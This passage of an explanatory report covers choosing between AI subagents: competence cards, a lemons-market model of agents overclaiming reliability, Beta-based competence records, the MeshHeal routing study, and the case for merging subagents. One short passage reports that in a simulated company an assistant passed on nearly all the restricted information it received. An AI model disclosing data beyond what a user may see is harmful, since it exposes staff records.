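A subagent that is right 95% of the time can therefore have the same card as one that is right 30% of the time. A hypothetical card for the finance subagent shows what the usual format omits.

| Field | Usual card | Fuller card |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Answers questions about pay and benefits | Answers questions about monthly payroll totals |
| Success rate | | 90% |
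| Limits | | Cannot open the staff handbook |
| Evidence | | 98 past questions, checked against the ledger |
| Version and date | | Current model, tested this month, expires in 30 days |

Some agent registries verify who controls an agent and who published its description. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes such a registry and notes that a description alone doesn't establish that an agent is fit for use. A valid signature on the finance subagent's card would prove who issued the card, but not that the card was accurate.

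*RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller card for robot skills. The card lists the conditions that must hold before the robot starts, the ways the skill can fail and the evidence needed to confirm success. The software first removes every option whose conditions don't hold. It can then rank the rest by a score that rewards predicted success and subtracts penalties for risk, uncertainty, delay, cost and past failures. The weights in the score are uncalibrated, but filtering before ranking is useful in itself. The company's own settings show whether finance can open the handbook, so a router could exclude finance from leave questions without estimating its success rate. The router would still have to recognise that a question needs the handbook.

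### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which lowers the average further. Mittal argues that the same could happen in an open network where companies offer agents to one another.

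Suppose that a share λ of the providers have reliable agents with a success rate of *r*_high, and the others have agents with a rate of *r*_low. If all the cards look alike, a caller can expect a success rate of only

λ*r*_high + (1 − λ)*r*_low

Mittal's simulation uses rates of 92% for reliable providers and 55% for unreliable ones. If half the providers are reliable, the caller can expect 73.5%. A reliable provider could put "92%" on its card, but an unreliable one could copy the claim for free, so callers would learn to ignore it. Reliable providers also have to pay for better models and testing but earn no more than unreliable ones, so they have a reason to stop paying or to leave. Once only a quarter of the providers are reliable, the expected rate is 64%, and it continues to fall towards 55%.

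Mittal proves that, under these assumptions, no free and unverified claim can separate good providers from bad ones. In the simulation, the share of providers investing in reliability fell from half to almost zero within a few rounds. The simulation illustrates the proof but doesn't test it against reality, because it involved no language models and Mittal set all the success rates.

### Evidence, test tasks and reputation

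Economists have three standard remedies for hidden quality, and Mittal adapts each of them to agents.

A provider can attach evidence to its claim about what an agent can do. In Mittal's example, an agent summarises contract clauses correctly about 91% of the time. Its card includes the test's name, size and date, and a warning that accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens. The claim covers one version of the model and expires after 30 days. If others can repeat the test, making a false claim is risky for the provider.

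A caller can also send test tasks whose answers it already knows. In the invented company, three leave questions would usually be enough to expose the finance subagent. If it has an independent 30% chance of getting each one right, it will pass all three only 2.7% of the time, while the HR subagent will pass 86% of the time. Small differences are much harder to detect, since a subagent with a 90% success rate would still pass all three 73% of the time. An independent tester could publish signed results so that each caller doesn't have to repeat the tests. The tester might be dishonest, so Mittal wants the tests to be public and repeatable, but concedes that repeating a test won't reveal that the tester chose unusually easy tasks.

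The third remedy is reputation. Each checked result changes an agent's record, so a false claim can cost its provider future work.

These remedies work only if overclaiming costs more than it gains. Let *g* be the extra income from appearing reliable, *h* the cost to a reliable provider of proving its quality, and *c* the additional cost to an unreliable provider of faking the proof. Honest claims are then the better choice for both when

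*h* ≤ *g* and *h* + *c* > *g*

If *h* is negligible, the condition is *c* > *g*. Suppose appearing reliable is worth €100 a month and faking the proof costs €60 in total. An unreliable provider then gains €40 by faking it. Harder tests that raise the cost of faking to €120 remove this incentive, as long as reliable providers can pass them for less than €100.

Reputation can supply part of *c*. Mittal puts the expected loss from being caught at roughly

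*pg*δ/(1 − δ)

where *p* is the chance of being caught in each period and δ is the value of next period's income relative to this period's. With δ at 0.9, the loss is 9*pg*, so reputation alone deters overclaiming only if *p* is above about 11%. If callers notice just 5% of the false claims in each period, the expected loss is less than half the gain. Reputation is therefore weakest against confident wrong results, which callers seldom notice.

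### Limits of the argument

Mittal's remedies assume that providers keep the same identity and deal with callers repeatedly. Otherwise, a provider with a bad record could return under a new name. The remedies also require at least some tasks whose answers someone can check.

In Mittal's model, each provider knows whether its agent is reliable and chooses what to claim. Yet Mittal describes the typical confident wrong result as an honest report of a mistaken belief. A penalty can't deter a mistake that nobody knows about, though it may encourage providers to test their agents. Test tasks can expose a false claim whether or not it was deliberate.

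A company that owns all its subagents has no such market. Its HR subagent won't withdraw just because its finance subagent has an equally impressive description, and neither earns a fee. A bad description is more likely to come from careless writing. In the contract test, the generalist's self-ratings were accurate on average, and more than half of the contracts went to the wrong reviewer even with an attested registry. The company still needs evidence about its subagents, but it can inspect their permissions and test them without designing penalties.

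### Building a competence record

The simplest competence record counts right and wrong results for each subagent and type of task. To turn the counts into an estimate, a company can use a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, then after *s* right results and *f* wrong ones the distribution is Beta(*s* + 1, *f* + 1), and its mean is

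(*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2)

Here is an invented record for the finance subagent.

| Type of task | Right | Wrong | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payroll totals | 89 | 9 | 90% | 83% to 95% |
| Overtime pay | 8 | 0 | 90% | 66% to almost 100% |
| Sick pay | 2 | 0 | 75% | 29% to 99% |
| Pension transfers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |

The estimates for payroll totals and overtime are the same, but the overtime estimate is much less certain. The estimate for sick pay is based on only two results, so it depends heavily on the starting assumption. At the earlier prices, a subagent is worth using above 68%, so finance seems good enough for sick pay. But if the company knows that subagents without the handbook usually get about 30% of such questions right, and gives that knowledge the weight of ten past results, two successes raise the estimate only to 42%.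 For rare tasks, the company would do better to run some test questions or have a person check the answers than to rely on either figure.

Measuring success rates in narrow categories takes a lot of data. A company needs about 140 results to estimate a success rate near 90% to within five percentage points. Doing this for five subagents on each of ten types of task would take about 7,000 results.

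Broader categories accumulate results faster, but their averages can hide unusual tasks. In the earlier payroll example, the finance subagent usually succeeded but almost always failed when the explanation depended on a leave rule. Its average success rate predicts next month's payroll results well overall, but very badly for an employee whose question involves leave. Counting those questions separately would help only if an early tool result identified them.

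The record also depends on the check that decides which results are right. If a subagent's true success rate is *p* and the check catches a share *d* of its errors, the recorded rate will be

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

assuming that the check never rejects a right answer. Finance is right on 30% of leave questions. If the check catches only 20% of its errors, the record will show 86%. A careful check of a small random sample can therefore be more useful than a weak check of every result.

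Old results lose value when the subagent changes. Mittal proposes that a new model version should cancel the earlier evidence until someone tests the agent again. A less drastic option is to keep the old counts at a tenth of their weight. The 89 right and 9 wrong payroll results would then count as 8.9 and 0.9, which lowers the estimate to 84% and makes it much less certain. A change in access also makes a subagent's record outdated, just as it makes a trained router outdated.

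### From Contract Net to MeshHeal

Programmers had to choose between agents long before language models existed. In the Contract Net protocol, which Smith published in 1980, computers bid for one another's tasks. According to Mittal, research in this tradition largely assumed that agents cooperated and described their competence truthfully. Later trust models relied on past behaviour instead. EigenTrust, a 2003 method for file-sharing networks, combines users' ratings of one another and gives more weight to ratings from trusted users.

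*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines agents' declared abilities with a record of past work. It has no orchestrator. The first agent to receive a task infers which abilities the task requires, and each agent's software compares the abilities still missing with that agent's own.

| Overlap with the missing abilities | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| None | Passes the task on without attempting it |
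| Some | Does its part and passes on the rest |
| All | Finishes the task and proposes the answer |

The software then sends unfinished work towards the nearest agent that has an ability the current one lacks. This rule is fixed, so it doesn't depend on the language model detecting its own limits. A finance subagent whose declared abilities didn't include reading the handbook would forward a question about leave, however confident its model was.

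Declared abilities can become outdated, so another agent with the relevant ability reviews every result. Low scores or disagreement trigger a review by a committee of two, which can replace the result. The system also compares each agent's scores with those of others doing the same kind of work, and stops giving ordinary tasks to an agent that repeatedly scores well below them. It still gives that agent occasional trial tasks, so the agent can return if it improves.

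Chen and colleagues tested the system with six agents on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge questions. Partway through, they switched two of the agents to a much weaker model.

| System | Accuracy before the switch | Accuracy after | Tokens per task after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony (parallel plans and voting) | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| RAPS (routing by reputation) | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
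| AutoGen (central manager) | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

The comparison is harsh on AutoGen because one of the two weakened agents was the manager that handled every task. MeshHeal's advantage over Symphony was mainly its lower cost. In a second experiment, where the weakened agents later recovered, Chen and colleagues measured 81.2% for MeshHeal and 80.6% for Symphony. MeshHeal took an average of 8 tasks to exclude one weakened agent and 12 to exclude the other. Each agent returned to normal work about 45 tasks after it recovered.

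The experiment simulated competence by swapping models. A healthy agent used gpt-oss-120b for its declared abilities and a one-billion-parameter Llama model for everything else. Its declarations were therefore true until it was weakened, and a misrouted task went to an obviously worse model. Reviewers gave healthy agents an average score of 0.89 out of 1 and weakened ones 0.08. The finance subagent's "12 weeks" would be much harder to detect, because a good model wrote it and lacked only the document. MeshHeal still identified both weakened agents when the weak model had four billion parameters, but Chen and colleagues did not test agents that differed in documents or permissions.

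They swapped models because prompts had failed to create real differences in competence. In a test of five models, they wrote in the agent's instructions that certain abilities were unreliable. Accuracy fell on those abilities, but for four of the models it also fell on the assigned abilities, which should have been unaffected. The accuracy gap between the two sets of abilities grew by only 1.5 to 5.8 percentage points. An experiment that creates specialists by prompt alone can therefore hide misrouting, because the "wrong" specialist often still gets the right answer.

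### The case for fewer subagents

If several subagents differ only in their prompts, a company may have little reason to choose between them. According to Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026), many businesses would do better with one agent that loads the tools and instructions of several subagents only when needed. In comparisons of several customers' systems, this design often gave better results than a team of subagents or a single very long prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay.

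Anthropic observes that companies tend to give each team its own subagent, so the system copies the organisation chart. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of Anthropic's article, describes the results: details disappear in handoffs, subagents overlap, teams add contradictory rules to prompts, and each team tests only its own part. One customer found a single agent about twice as fast as its multi-agent system. Cornelißen also notes that Anthropic doesn't name the customers and that the article promotes the company's own migration tools.

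The case for merging subagents is clearest when work crosses departments. To handle a return, an agent may need to check the customer's order history, current basket and the catalogue. *Anthropic开源电商Agent首曝实测数据*, a Chinese report from 华尔街见闻 on Anthropic's design for shopping agents, explains that separate subagents must either fetch the same data repeatedly or pass the request back and forth.

Practitioners report similar problems in programming. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes a Claude Code session in which two of four subagents had to learn the same part of the code independently. Garg now keeps tasks together when they require the same knowledge. In a later session, Garg discovered that subagents had not inherited the main agent's active skills, so the handoff itself had created a mismatch by leaving them without instructions that the orchestrator had. Willison (2026)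 warns against splitting work among dozens of specialists, because the main coding agent can debug and review its own output if it has enough tokens left. In *Building an internal agent*, a developer recalls often thinking that subagents were necessary and then finding a more natural alternative.

These are individual experiences, and Garg presents the conclusions as a working belief. The controlled evidence is mixed. In *Lost in Delegation*, forced delegation reduced accuracy in most comparisons, but by amounts that varied widely between models.

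### What separate subagents still offer

Anthropic still recommends subagents when a full context measurably harms a single agent's work, or when several tasks can run in parallel with fresh contexts. In Garg's session, three subagents finished in about 12 minutes and would have taken roughly 25 one after another. They also kept failed attempts and long files out of the orchestrator's context, until the orchestrator fetched a full transcript to check on progress.

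Another reason to split an agent is that, according to Cornelißen, it gets worse at choosing tools once its prompt contains more than 30 to 50 tool definitions. gu-log (2026), a blog summarising earlier advice from Anthropic, describes an agent with over 40 tools that kept choosing the wrong operations. The errors disappeared after its developers divided the work among specialists with 8 to 10 tools each, but the orchestrator then had to choose the right specialist. Loading tool descriptions only when needed may avoid both problems, but only if the agent searches for the right tool.

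Restricted access is the hardest benefit to replace. The payroll ledger contains everyone's pay, and a company may not want the agent that answers general questions to read it. But a separate subagent isn't enough protection. In one of Ma and colleagues' simulated companies, the assistant passed on almost all the restricted information specialists gave it, so the software also has to check what the employee is allowed to see.

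According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic's shopping design transfers the whole conversation to a specialised agent if one already exists for work with strict rules. The specialist can then talk to the customer directly, so the main agent doesn't have to summarise its answer.

### Mismatches that remain with a single agent

Merging the HR and finance agents would solve the original problem if the new agent could open both the handbook and the ledger, but it wouldn't solve every competence mismatch.

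| Cause of the mismatch | Effect of merging | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A brief or report omitted a detail | Removes that handoff | The agent may overlook the detail in a long context |
| Another subagent had the document or tool | Gives the agent access | The agent may answer without using it |
| The company withheld permission | None, unless the company changes its rules | Wider access creates more opportunities for disclosure |
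| The subagent used a weak model | Replaces it with the main model | Some tasks may be too hard for that model as well |
| No agent could open the document | None | The agent may still guess |

An agent that has access to a source but doesn't use it can make the same mistake as a misrouted subagent. Cornelißen describes a customer-support system that became faster after its developers merged the subagents. But when a customer asked about a delivery date, the main agent answered instead of checking with the shipping specialist.

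In the invented company, misrouting 10% of the leave questions gave an overall success rate of 88.5%. Suppose a merged agent opens the handbook for 90% of the questions and gets 95% of those right, but answers the rest from memory and gets only 30% of them right. Its success rate would also be 88.5%, so the merger would have eliminated misrouting without reducing wrong answers. A rule that the agent must read the current handbook before answering would prevent it from answering from memory, whether the company uses one agent or several.

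Anthropic therefore advises companies to merge one subagent at a time and compare the results task by task. As Cornelißen reports, about ten sample tasks with known good results are enough to start, and the company should run each one several times, because in one example a new failure appeared in only one of two runs. But ten tasks are too few to approve a merged subagent. If merging introduces an error that affects 5% of tasks, a random sample of ten will contain no affected task about 60% of the time.
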